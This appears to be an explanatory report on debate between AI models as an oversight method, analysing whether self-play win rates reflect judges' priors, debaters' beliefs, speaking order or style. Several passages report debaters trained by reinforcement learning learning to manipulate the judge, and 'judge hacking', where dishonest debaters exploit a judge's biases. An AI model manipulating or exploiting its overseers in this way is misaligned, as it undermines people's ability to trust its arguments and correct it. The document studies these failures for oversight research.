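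When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, the correct side won 79% of debates, even though the debates did not help the judge on average. With human judges, the correct side won only 58%, but the debates helped them considerably. A high win rate for the correct side is therefore weak evidence that the arguments led the judge to the right answer. Carro and colleagues showed how much a judge's initial beliefs matter by instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. The correct answer won 93% of debates when the judge held the true belief and 8% when it held the false one.

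The researchers also had panels of these judges discuss each debate after reading it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave way to the majority 26% of the time when they were right and 18% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%. The judges who were right gave way more often even though they had been more confident on average.

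Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may sometimes be more persuasive than right ones, which would be a problem for the argument for debate. But the evidence comes from discussions among judges rather than debates, and the researchers note that the judges with false beliefs may just have held to their instructions more firmly. The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models with different personas. In those panels, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were wrong than when they were right, by 28% to 11% in panels of seven. Panels made up of copies of one model may therefore be poor at deciding which side of a debate has the better case.

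### What the correct side's advantage depends on

Hidden information helps the correct side only if the judge can trust what the debaters reveal. Khan and colleagues tested this by removing the quotes and leaving only the arguments. Accuracy fell because the debater with the wrong answer could now invent its own version of the story. Accuracy was higher with only the quotes than with both quotes and arguments, so in these debates arguing in ordinary prose helped the wrong side on balance.

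Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, dropped significantly after the second. This conflicts with the hope that a longer debate makes the correct answer easier to identify, at least when the judge has trouble following a long exchange.

The debater also has to know something that the judge doesn't, or notice something that the judge would miss. Carro and colleagues think debate may work best with a moderate gap in ability between the two. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater to learn much from it, while small open models may be too weak to assess its arguments. Human judges fit this account less well, because they gained the most even though their gap with the debater was presumably the largest. The researchers call their interpretation tentative, since they didn't vary the gap directly and people differ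 from models in more than ability.

Training the debaters can strengthen the correct side or teach both sides to exploit the judge. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cited by Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters by reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge.

How far these results apply to an open question depends on these conditions. Suppose two copies of a model debate whether charging drivers would shorten journeys in a city, and both can quote from a traffic study that the judge hasn't read. If a program checks the quotes, the debate is fairly close to the story experiments, in which the correct side did well. If the debaters cite studies from memory, it is closer to the science debates, in which the correct side had only a modest advantage with human judges.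 If they debate how much a cleaner's commuting costs should count against everyone else's time, none of these experiments is similar, because they all required questions with known answers.

### Win rates for single questions

The same judge accuracy can come from very different records on individual questions, so to interpret a 72–28 record, it would help to know how often the side with that winning record is correct. None of the papers on the experiments described above reports that figure, but two results from Khan and colleagues come close.

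In the researchers' main test with human judges, four to eight people judged each of 47 questions in a given format. Each person read a newly generated debate, so each question had only four to eight debates per format. Combining the verdicts on each question, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, which means the combined verdict was wrong on only one or two questions. In this setting, where the stories were hidden from the judges, quotes were checked and the human judges were careful, the side that did better over several debates was nearly always correct. The researchers couldn't tell whether the improvement came from averaging out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

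Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debate several times and took the majority verdict. This reduced its errors by 19%, or about 4 percentage points, which implies that the majority was still wrong on about 17% of the questions. Going beyond three verdicts brought no further improvement, so more readings of the same transcripts would not have corrected those errors. New debates might have corrected some of them.

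Khan and colleagues also plotted human accuracy for each of the 47 questions, but each question received so few verdicts that the rates are very imprecise. If the correct answer wins four of six verdicts, the Wilson interval for its win rate runs from 30% to 90%.

The missing measurement would be simple but expensive. Researchers could take several hundred questions with known answers, run 100 self-play debates on each with a fixed judge, and publish each side's win rate for every question. They could then count how often an answer that won about 72 of its 100 debates was correct. To be useful for open questions, the set would need to include many questions on which the judge starts out wrong or undecided. A judge that already knows the answers can produce lopsided results that nearly always favor the correct side, without learning anything from the debates.

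## Can the judge's prior opinion produce the same result?

A judge can favour one answer before reading the debate, and that answer can then win most of the debates even if both sides argue equally well. Suppose two copies of a model debate whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and the judge leans towards "yes". Over 100 debates, each side argues better in 50. "Yes" wins all 50 debates in which it argued better. It also wins 22 of the debates in which "no" argued better, because the judge's lean outweighs the difference in argument quality, so the final record is 72–28 for "yes".

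The usual precautions don't remove the judge's lean towards "yes". Self-play makes the debaters equal, and alternating the speaking order cancels a preference for the first or last speaker, but the lean is present in every debate, so running more debates doesn't remove it either.

A judge's prior opinion can be much stronger than in this example. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, most of the accuracy gap between judges told to hold true beliefs and judges told to hold false ones existed before they read anything. At that point, they chose the correct answer 91% of the time with the true belief and 13% with the false one.

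### An experiment with moral dilemmas

Carro and colleagues started their 2025 experiment with 300 questions that had no answer key: 200 from MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios, 50 dilemmas from cognitive science papers, and 50 matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker Anthropic model, judged every debate, with instructions to stay objective.

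Before the debates, the researchers asked each debater every question several times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded each question and dropped it if any of the four models changed its answer, which left 145 questions.

The models wrote at the same time in simultaneous debates and took turns in sequential ones. In sequential debates, one model also chose its side after reading a description of the judge that the researchers had written to clash with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty ahead of revenge might read that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes, though Haiku never played these characters.

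The models often switched to the side that the described judge would like, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description of the judge. In sequential debates, Haiku clearly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. The strongest debater was o3, which won 80% of its simultaneous debates against Gemini and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4.

All four models were also more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Each had a higher Elo rating for arguing its own view than for arguing against it. In simultaneous debates, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 gained substantially from arguing their own view, while the ratings of GPT-4o and Gemini fell sharply when they argued against theirs.

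However, when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that another model had written for opposite answers, it tended to rate the argument against that model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. GPT-5-chat was not told which answer the other model believed. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so leads to more elaborate arguments.

That may explain the ratings, but not why the better-rated arguments lost. Haiku may have shared the debaters' opinions. The paper groups the questions by the moral rule that the debaters put first, such as not breaking the law, which suggests that the four models mostly agreed. A judge with similar training could easily agree with them too. In that case, a model arguing for its own view was usually also arguing for the judge's.

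### Where the 84.5% agreement came from

In simultaneous debates, Haiku picked the same answer in an average of 84.5% of its 24 verdicts per question, and in sequential debates it did so in 85.9% of its 12. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. But they never asked Haiku for its opinion without a debate, and they leave measuring judges' beliefs to future work. A judge with no prior opinion would also have kept picking the same answer if one answer to each question had better reasons behind it.

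This second explanation is easy to believe for some of the questions, such as whether a judge should accept a large bribe to let a defendant go despite clear evidence of guilt. "No" has the better case, so it should win nearly every debate. But Haiku presumably favored "no" before reading any arguments, and that would produce the same record.

The way the researchers selected questions probably made such records more common. They dropped 155 questions on which rewording changed a model's answer. A model whose answer changes that easily may favor neither answer strongly, and debates on such a question would probably be close too. If Haiku had agreed with itself only 60% of the time on the dropped questions, which is about what chance alone produces with 24 verdicts, the average over all 300 questions would have been about 72% instead of 84.5%.

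Haiku chose its usual answer in 84.5% of verdicts, but the debaters still influenced it. If it had always picked the same answer to a question, every model would have won exactly half of its debates, because each argued both sides. Instead, o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini, so at least 30% of the verdicts in that pairing must have gone against Haiku's usual answer. The same calculation gives an average of at least 14% across all six pairings, so differences between the debaters can account for nearly all of the 15.5% of verdicts that went against the usual answer. Self-play removes those differences, so it might have produced even more lopsided records on the same questions.

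The experiment's best evidence for a prior opinion comes from sessions in which Haiku heard only one side. A single model argued for an answer and replied to Haiku's questions. The researchers ran eight sessions per question, alternating the answer the model defended. If Haiku had always believed the model, each answer would have won half of the sessions. Instead, one answer won 77.7% of them on average. Even if that answer won every session in which the model defended it, it must also have won about 55% of the sessions in which the model defended the other answer.

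Chance explains part of this, since eight coin tosses split about 64–36 on average. But Haiku often chose an answer that nobody had defended. It must have relied on its prior knowledge or values, or found the case for the other answer weak by its own standards.

### Model judges on questions that divide people

A judge's prior would be easier to separate from real support if neither answer was better supported, because any lopsided win record would then have another cause. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, using about 900 questions that divide people. Where they had enough human answers, they generally kept questions on which neither answer was favoured by more than 70% of respondents. The questions include whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, whether parallel universes exist, and whether doctors should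 paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis.

The researchers asked five models these questions directly and let them answer that a question was debatable. They then ran self-play debates in which two copies of each model argued and a third copy judged. The judge could declare a tie, but the models still took sides more often as judges than when they answered directly. This held for nearly all models on moral dilemmas, controversial questions and matters of taste. Other areas had exceptions. For example, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, became more neutral about social norms after debates.

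Radharapu and colleagues also kept the judge the same while changing the debaters, and the share of debates the judge declared a tie barely changed. They conclude that a judge's stance is probably its own, however persuasive the transcript. The result shows that judges differ in how willing they are to take sides, but it is weaker evidence that they keep choosing the same side. A judge that takes a side in 90% of debates, whichever models are debating, could still choose "yes" with one pair of debaters and "no" with another.

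A legal experiment suggests that arguments can strongly influence a judge's decision. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes how researchers tested 20 models as judges of legal cases, assigning advocates to sides at random and repeating the procedure 24,000 times. Because of the random assignment, a judge's preference for one advocate had to come from the arguments, not from sympathy for one party. Oisin Suttle, one of the researchers, told Legal Futures that the models' legal conclusions were "substantially shaped by the arguments presented to them." This fits Haiku's preference for o3, but it doesn't rule out a prior lean, because a judge can start with a strong lean and still respond to better advocacy.

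An even split among people doesn't prove that two answers are equally well supported either, because many of those people may not have seen the evidence. The judges in this experiment tended to answer "no" when asked whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections, and the research could give a judge good reason to take a side. The benchmark also asks whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether that question belongs in it.

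Researchers could run many debates on questions of taste to learn how lopsided a record can get when neither answer is better supported. For example, it is hard to see what evidence could show that live music is more enjoyable than recorded music for everyone. If "live" won 72 of 100 debates, the cause would probably be the judge, the debaters or the wording.

### People with strong opinions

Another way to study a judge's prior is to record it before the debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, did this with 68 people, half of whom accepted mainstream science on Covid-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. They judged debates about 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, citing sources, and the judges could question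 them. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate.

Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Judges with mainstream views changed their answer in only 24% of debates and sceptics in 28%, so roughly three-quarters of the verdicts matched the judge's initial opinion. But when judges did change their answer, they more often moved to the right one. Judges with mainstream views went from wrong to right in about 15.5% of debates and from right to wrong in 8.6%.

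Judges who started out wrong were less likely to correct themselves if they were confident:

| Judge's confidence before the debate | Wrong judges who switched to the right answer | Right judges who switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low (under 40%) | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| Strong (over 70%) | 33.3% | 13.1% |

Suppose 100 people who are confident in the same false answer each judge a debate about it. If they switched as often as the people in the bottom row, the false answer would win 67 debates to 33. That is close to a 72–28 record, even though the debates would have persuaded a third of the judges to abandon the false answer.

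Rahman and colleagues also used model judges. Those without a persona reached 69.8% accuracy, about the same as the human judges. Those that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. This change was an improvement, but on a question without an answer key, it would appear only as a different side win rate. Nobody could tell whether the persona had made the judge better or just given it another opinion.

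### Adding more judges

A panel of judges can correct for one judge's lean if its members tend to be right, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely if they tend to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews mathematical results on when groups decide better than individuals. If each of 101 jurors has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. If each juror has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

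Collecting a hundred verdicts from one judge model averages out the randomness in those verdicts, but not the judge's prior opinion, which affects all of them.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) discuss this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's biases. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a diverse jury might reduce the danger, but predict that a majority vote will preserve a bias that the jurors share. They also stress the worst case, because a judge that is right about most claims can still be unsafe if debaters can steer the argument towards the few it gets wrong.

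In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies voted for the correct answer 54% of the time with three judges and 56% with seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About half of the copies had been instructed to hold a false belief. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. But those judges also had different personas, so the gain may not have come from mixing models. Majority votes by human judges were right 43% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards.

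Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which an automated grader called Jev was confident but wrong. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. The models were grading answers against written criteria, not judging debates, and the sample included only cases Jev got wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how often judges share errors in general. It does show that a panel of three models can fail to correct a fourth model's mistakes.

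In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for ways to make debate tolerate some systematic error by human judges. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how experiments could establish a judge's error rate when many important questions have no source of ground truth. The same difficulty applies to choosing a jury for an open question. Even if researchers find that the jurors disagree, they can't check whether the jurors' errors cancel out.

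### Asking the judge without any arguments

Even when researchers can't measure a judge's accuracy, they can measure its prior opinion by asking it the question without showing it a debate. Kenton and colleagues used this method, called a no-argument baseline, in their 2024 comparison. Elasky and colleagues used a version in which the judge saw only the proposed answer.

To use this with a self-play record, a researcher could ask the judge model the question 100 times, swapping which answer comes first, with the same temperature setting as in the debates. The share of replies that favour A can then be compared with A's side win rate. These hypothetical results all involve the same 72–28 record:

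| A's share without arguments | A's share after debate | Effect of the debates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | Moved the judge towards A |
| 28% | 72% | Reversed the judge's opinion |
| 72% | 72% | No overall change |
| 90% | 72% | Moved the judge towards B |

In the last row, A still wins most of the debates, but the arguments made the judge less favourable to A. Someone who saw only the win rate would wrongly conclude that A argued better.

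The baseline depends on how the researcher asks the judge for its opinion. When Radharapu and colleagues gave GPT-4o bare one-word answers to evaluate, it scored both very low and showed almost no preference between them. If the researcher makes the judge choose, a small preference can decide every reply, especially at temperature zero, so it helps to ask for a confidence rating as well. Letting the judge reason before it answers also changes what the baseline measures, because the judge may come up with the main arguments by itself. Comparing baselines with and without reasoning would show how much of the judge's preference depends on those arguments.

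An unchanged result is harder to interpret. If A has 72% both before and after the debates, the judge may have ignored the arguments, or the two cases may have been equally strong. The debates may also have repeated good arguments that the judge already knew. And if A starts at 98%, even excellent arguments for it can barely raise the figure.

One way to test this is to show the same transcripts to judges with different priors. If A wins about 70% of the time both with judges who lean towards A and with judges who lean towards B, the judges' lean can't be the main cause. Using judges who already disagree is more reliable than telling a model to adopt an opinion. Carro and colleagues took the second approach in 2026. They told the judge to speak from an assigned viewpoint but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that a judge may have found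 these instructions contradictory.

### When the judge is well informed

An informed judge's prior opinion is itself evidence, although the discussion so far has treated it as something to remove. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 93% of the time before reading a debate. If it leaned towards one answer to a similar question, that would be a good reason to favour that answer. Background knowledge also helps a judge assess arguments, for example by giving it grounds to doubt a study that contradicts everything else it has learned about a subject. A judge with no prior knowledge might be fooled more easily.

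That is a good reason to take the judge's opinion seriously, but not to count that opinion as evidence from the debates. Suppose a patient asks a doctor whether to have an operation, and the doctor says yes. The doctor then judges 100 debates about the operation and picks "yes" in 72 of them. If the doctor's original opinion decided most of those verdicts, counting both the doctor's advice and the full debate record would count much of the same evidence twice.

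The value of a judge's opinion also depends on the question. Gemini's 93% came from factual questions about science and technology. No similar score exists for whether shorter journeys justify charging a hospital cleaner more to drive to work. A model's opinion on that question may reflect how its developer trained it to weigh fairness against convenience, and a reader with different priorities has little reason to defer to it. If the judge already said "yes" 72% of the time before reading a debate, a 72–28 record gives that reader almost no reason to think "yes" had the better arguments.

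## Does the result only repeat what the debating model already believes?

A lopsided record can come from the debaters as well as the judge. Suppose a researcher asks a model directly whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and it almost always answers "yes". The researcher then has two copies of the model debate the question 100 times, and "yes" wins 72 debates. The researcher may have learned only that the model favours "yes", which its direct answers had already shown.

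Self-play win rates may only repeat what the model already believes, because both debaters have the same knowledge, gaps and training. If the model believes "yes" (its answer when it has no side to defend), it may argue better for "yes" than for "no". The judge may also share this belief.

A model that believes "yes" has probably read more good material in favour of "yes", so both copies have more to draw on when they argue that side. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when defending their own view, although another model rated their arguments against it more highly. If the belief comes from good evidence, the win rate repeats the belief but isn't misleading. But if the model learned about driving charges mostly from cities where the charges worked, it would know a dozen benefits and few of the complaints that led other cities to drop them. Neither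 copy could bring up the complaints it hadn't learned about, and "yes" would win just as often.

### Debaters that concede

A debater can also lose by conceding. Suppose the copy arguing "no" concedes in 44 of 100 debates, and each side wins 28 of the other 56. "Yes" then wins 72–28 overall, even though the two sides won equally often when both argued.

Models often conceded when Khan and colleagues assigned them a wrong answer. On an open question, a reader can't tell whether a copy of the model conceded because its side was weak or because the model had been trained to disagree with that side. Throwing out the conceded debates doesn't solve this problem, because the copy may have conceded in the debates where its opponent argued best.

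Experimenters have tried several ways to prevent concessions. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues tied each assigned statement to a broader position. For example, the debater assigned the statement that US policy on supersonic aviation was limited to exploratory research also had to argue consistently with the claim that supersonic aircraft had never existed. This made it harder for the debater to move towards the opponent's position.

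Radharapu and colleagues used another copy of the model as a critic to make sure each side kept to its position. But when Khan and colleagues had a critic suggest improvements to draft arguments, concessions became more common, because the critic sometimes asked the debater with the wrong answer for things it couldn't provide. The researchers responded by repeating the assigned answer in the revision request and explicitly telling the debater not to concede.

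These measures can stop a debater from openly conceding, but they can't make it argue forcefully, and it may still hedge every claim.

### A judge with the same belief

Model judges tend to favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models, all released in 2024, mark other models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across all nine judges, models that made similar mistakes to the judge got higher marks than their accuracy could explain.

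Similarly, in the debates reported in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, a GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and a Llama judge with a Llama debater.

Self-play cancels a judge's preference for familiar writing, because the judge is equally similar to both debaters, but a mistake that the judge and the debating model share can still bias the result. If both wrongly believe that a herbal remedy shortens colds, the judge already agrees with the copy arguing "yes" before the debate starts.

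Researchers can measure this overlap on questions with known answers. For questions with two options, and counting only each model's preferred answer, the measure that Goel and colleagues use comes down to

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. A judge whose similarity to the debater is near zero is less likely to share its errors, but such judges may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

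### Models that listen to themselves debate

*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) tested whether a model's opinions survive a debate between its own copies. It used statements from the Political Compass (a political questionnaire), plus conspiracy theories and nonsense claims, such as that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles. One copy of a model rated its agreement with a statement on a scale from −10 to 10. Two other copies then debated the statement, and the first copy rated it again.

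Both sides argued normally in "fair" debates, but in "biased" debates the researchers told the copy defending the model's original opinion to make vague or illogical arguments. They also reworded the statements to see how much the ratings moved without any debate. The table gives the average rating shift, in points, for five of the models.

| Model | Rewording | Fair debate | Biased debate |
|---|---|---|---|
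| Qwen2 72B | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| GPT-4 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Llama 70B | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama 7B | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |

Debates shifted Qwen2's opinions less than rewording did. If it judged debates between its own copies, the win rates would probably just repeat its direct answers. Mistral Large shifted much more when its own side argued badly, so weak arguments for one side can greatly affect the outcome. The smallest Llama model shifted almost nine points in both kinds of debate, so the quality of the arguments seems to have made little difference to it. Rennard and colleagues treat a large shift as a sign that the model held its original opinion weakly, but it could also mean that the model is easily swayed.

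Fair debates often strengthened a model's original opinion, especially if it had a moderate lean. This is close to what we would expect if debate only repeated the model's existing beliefs, since a model can become more certain after reading only arguments it wrote itself. But fair debates also sometimes changed a model's mind, particularly where its opinion had been strong, and they shifted GPT-4's opinions on social issues more than biased debates did.

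The experiment measured changes in ratings, not wins. In the paper's printed prompts, the side disagreeing with the statement always speaks first and the side agreeing with it speaks last, so some of the change in ratings may come from speaking order.

Twenty people also rated 16 of the statements before and after fair debates. None of the people changed their rating on abortion rights by even one point, but they were easier to persuade about misinformation and nonsense.

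### Asking the debaters who is winning

A researcher who distrusts the judge might ask each debater how likely it is to win. In a 2025 experiment, researchers staged 60 policy debates among ten models and had each debater privately rate its chance of winning after every round. The average rating rose from 72.9% at the start to 83% by the final round. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides rated their chances at 75% or more at the same time.

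The models were overconfident even when they debated identical copies of themselves. Their average confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, but it should have been 50% because only one copy can win. Confidence still rose when the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

Debaters' forecasts therefore can't replace a judge. Comparing the two forecasts might remove some of the overconfidence. If the copy arguing "yes" puts its chances at 80% and the copy arguing "no" puts its own at 70%, the ten-point gap may favor "yes". But the gap would be another measure of the model's opinion, and the debates were supposed to go beyond that opinion.

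### Can arguing add anything?

If a model is well informed, its belief is evidence. Suppose it answers nine out of ten questions about transport research correctly. If its debates always favour the answer it already believes, they will favour the right answer nine times out of ten. The debate record then adds nothing to the model's opinion, but a reader who didn't know that opinion could still learn from the record.

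Debate adds something to the model's direct answer only if that answer leaves out something the model knows. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that debate adds anything. It studies a different kind of AI debate, in which copies of a model discuss a question freely and then vote. In its theoretical model, each copy keeps a weight for every answer and adds one to an answer's weight whenever another copy gives that answer.

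Suppose a copy of the model starts with a weight of 3 for A and 1 for B, so its belief in A is 75%. It hears answers from four other copies with the same belief. On average, three say A and one says B, which brings the weights to 6 and 2, still 75%. In a particular discussion, all four might say A, which would raise the belief to 87.5%, or they might split evenly, which would lower it to 62.5%. The average belief stays at 75% however many rounds they hold. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

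The experiments broadly agreed. Over seven sets of questions, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% accuracy. The best form of discussion among five copies averaged 73.8%, and a simple majority vote without discussion averaged 76.9%. Voting's lead over discussion came entirely from one set of arithmetic problems. The two methods scored about the same on the other six sets, so discussion there added almost nothing beyond asking the model several times and taking a vote.

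But the copies in this theory only count each other's answers and don't assess the reasons for them, so the theory leaves out what debate is supposed to contribute. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a step in which each copy criticises what it has read before it updates its belief. If that criticism favours the truth on average, belief in the right answer rises from round to round. The paper argues that training can produce this kind of criticism, but a model that hasn't been trained to debate may not produce it.

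Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied models' discussions of 50 political and social questions from an opinion survey. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly affected how much the models said they agreed with one another, but their answers hardly changed. Members ended with the option they had started with in at least 92% of comparisons, whether the groups contained copies of one model or different models. The arguments did somewhat weaken Qwen3.8-27B's support for its own reasoning. After a challenge, its most likely rating of its earlier statement fell from complete agreement to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases, even though it kept its answer. These models had already committed to an answer, so a judge reading the same exchange for the first time might change its view more.

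The best evidence that arguing can add to what a model already believes comes from tasks where a computer can check the answer. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer and the critic were the same model. Where adding the critic helped, the critic could point to an input on which a program failed, or to a mismatch between a puzzle and the proposed rule. So a model can find errors in an answer it has just given. Elasky and colleagues say it is still only a hypothesis that this carries over to areas without such checks.

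Something similar could happen with the driving charge. Asked directly, a model might answer that a charge would shorten journeys because fewer people would drive. A copy that has to argue "no" might point out that the emptier roads could attract vans from delivery companies willing to pay the charge. The model already had this information, but its direct answer didn't use it.

### Comparing the debates with direct answers

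To find out whether debating added anything, researchers can compare each side win rate with the debating model's own answers. They would ask the model the question 100 times without assigning a side, in several fair wordings and with the two answers in both orders. This is a different baseline from the judge's opinion before the debate, unless the same model does both jobs. Four patterns are possible, shown here with made-up figures:

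| Direct answers for A | Debates won by A | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | Both favour A |
| 20% | 72% | Debates reverse the direct answer |
| 50% | 72% | Only the debates favour A |
| 90% | 50% | Only the direct answers favour A |

When the model's own opinion and the debate win rate both favour A, the debates may have tested that opinion or just repeated it, and we can't tell which from the win rate. The transcripts may still contain useful arguments, but a reader who already knows the model's opinion shouldn't treat the win rate as a second, independent reason to believe A.

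A reversal, where the model answers B when asked directly but A wins more of the debates, is the most informative result because the debate record can't just be a copy of the model's opinion. A may have won because of a good argument that the direct answer missed, but it may also have won because the judge leaned towards A from the start or the format helped A.

If the model is undecided when asked directly but the debates favour A, the debates may have produced a reason to prefer A. But a model can look undecided because the direct question lets it say so, as the models that Radharapu and colleagues tested often did. Those models were most inclined to take sides when they compared two short statements without any debate, so being asked to compare was probably enough to make them choose. A fair test would allow ties in both the direct question and the debates, or in neither.

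If the model's direct answers favour A but the debate results don't, its opinion may rest on weak grounds, such as a habit from training that it can't defend. Or its reasons may be good but hard to explain. A model might recognise a losing chess position and still fail to convince a weak player in 450 words.

Questions with known answers can show how much weight to give a debate's result when it differs from the model's direct answer. Suppose direct answers are right on 80% of 1,000 two-answer questions and debate winners on 82%, and the two differ on 100 questions. The debate winner must then be right on 60 of those 100 and the direct answer on 40. The 95% interval for the debate winners' accuracy on such disagreements runs from about 50% to 69%, so a test of this size would only just show that debating helped.

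Researchers have no answer key for whether the city should charge drivers, but they could repeat the debates with the same judge and a second model that answers "no" when asked directly. If "yes" wins about 70% of the time with both models, the debaters' opinions can't be the main cause, although the judge's opinion still could be.

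## How far do wording, speaking order and style tilt the result?

"Yes" could win 72 of 100 debates about the driving charge because of how the researcher set them up, even if neither the judge nor the debating model had an opinion about the charge. For example, "yes" might always speak last, or the wording might leave "no" with more to prove. A framing advantage is a gain one side gets from wording, speaking order, burden of proof or style, regardless of the merits of its answer. Researchers can remove some of these advantages by changing the set-up and rerunning the debates.

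### Length, jargon and other matters of style

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested how far style can move human judges. They used the four detective stories in which one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debater spoke three times, first selecting facts that suited its side, then arguing, then rebutting. Both had the whole story and weren't allowed to invent evidence. The judges read only the debate and earned a bonus for picking the culprit.

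The researchers generated one ordinary debate per story, then made versions in which one side used a style meant to exploit a human bias. That side wrote at greater length, used professional-sounding jargon, relied on logical fallacies, or organised its whole case around the facts that opened the debate (anchoring). The researchers rewrote only that side's arguments and rebuttals. They sometimes manipulated the case against the culprit and sometimes the case against the innocent suspect, to separate the effect of style from the effect of being right. With two versions of each combination, this came to 68 debates.

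After exclusions, 369 people had judged one debate each.

| Manipulated side | People | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |

The average shift towards the manipulated side is 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is half the gap between the top two rows. That would turn an even record into about 59–41.

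The bottom row complicates this. Compared with the ordinary debates, manipulating the second speaker's case lowered the first speaker's win rate by 21 points, but manipulating the first speaker's case did not raise it. The first speaker may have had little room to improve, or the baseline may be inaccurate, since 51 of 72 verdicts is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 59% to 80%.

No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect. The estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but only about 75 people saw each one. The length result also mixes style with content, because the longer versions contained an extra supporting reason.

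The 8.6 points may overstate the usual effect of these styles, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They regenerated the rest. However, only 30% of people correctly named the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

In self-play, both copies normally have the same instructions, so style affects the side win rate only if the two answers attract different styles. For example, the copy defending the driving charge might write about price elasticity and traffic modelling while its opponent describes a cleaner's journey to work. Researchers can limit differences in length with a word cap, as Radharapu and colleagues did with 100 words per answer, but there is no equally simple way to limit jargon. A better judge helps only partly,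 since Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that stronger model judges were less biased towards long answers, but still somewhat biased.

### Speaking first or last

People in the detective experiment identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the ordinary debates, at 75% to 32%. Liu and colleagues read this as a substantial order effect.

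But each story had only one speaking order, so the two stories in which the culprit's accuser opened may just have been easier. Even if order made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that those two stories had the highest accuracy. The reported p-value, below 0.001, assumes that the 369 people are independent evidence and doesn't account for there being only four stories.

Comparing different judges on the same transcripts avoids this problem. On the four ordinary debates, people chose the first speaker's suspect 71% of the time, while the six AI judges chose the second speaker's suspect in 15 of 24 verdicts. People and models read the same words, so the difficulty of the stories can't explain the difference. Fifteen of 24 is too few to establish that models favour the second speaker, but it is consistent with Carro and colleagues' finding that the second speaker had an advantage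 when a model judged debates in which the sides took turns.

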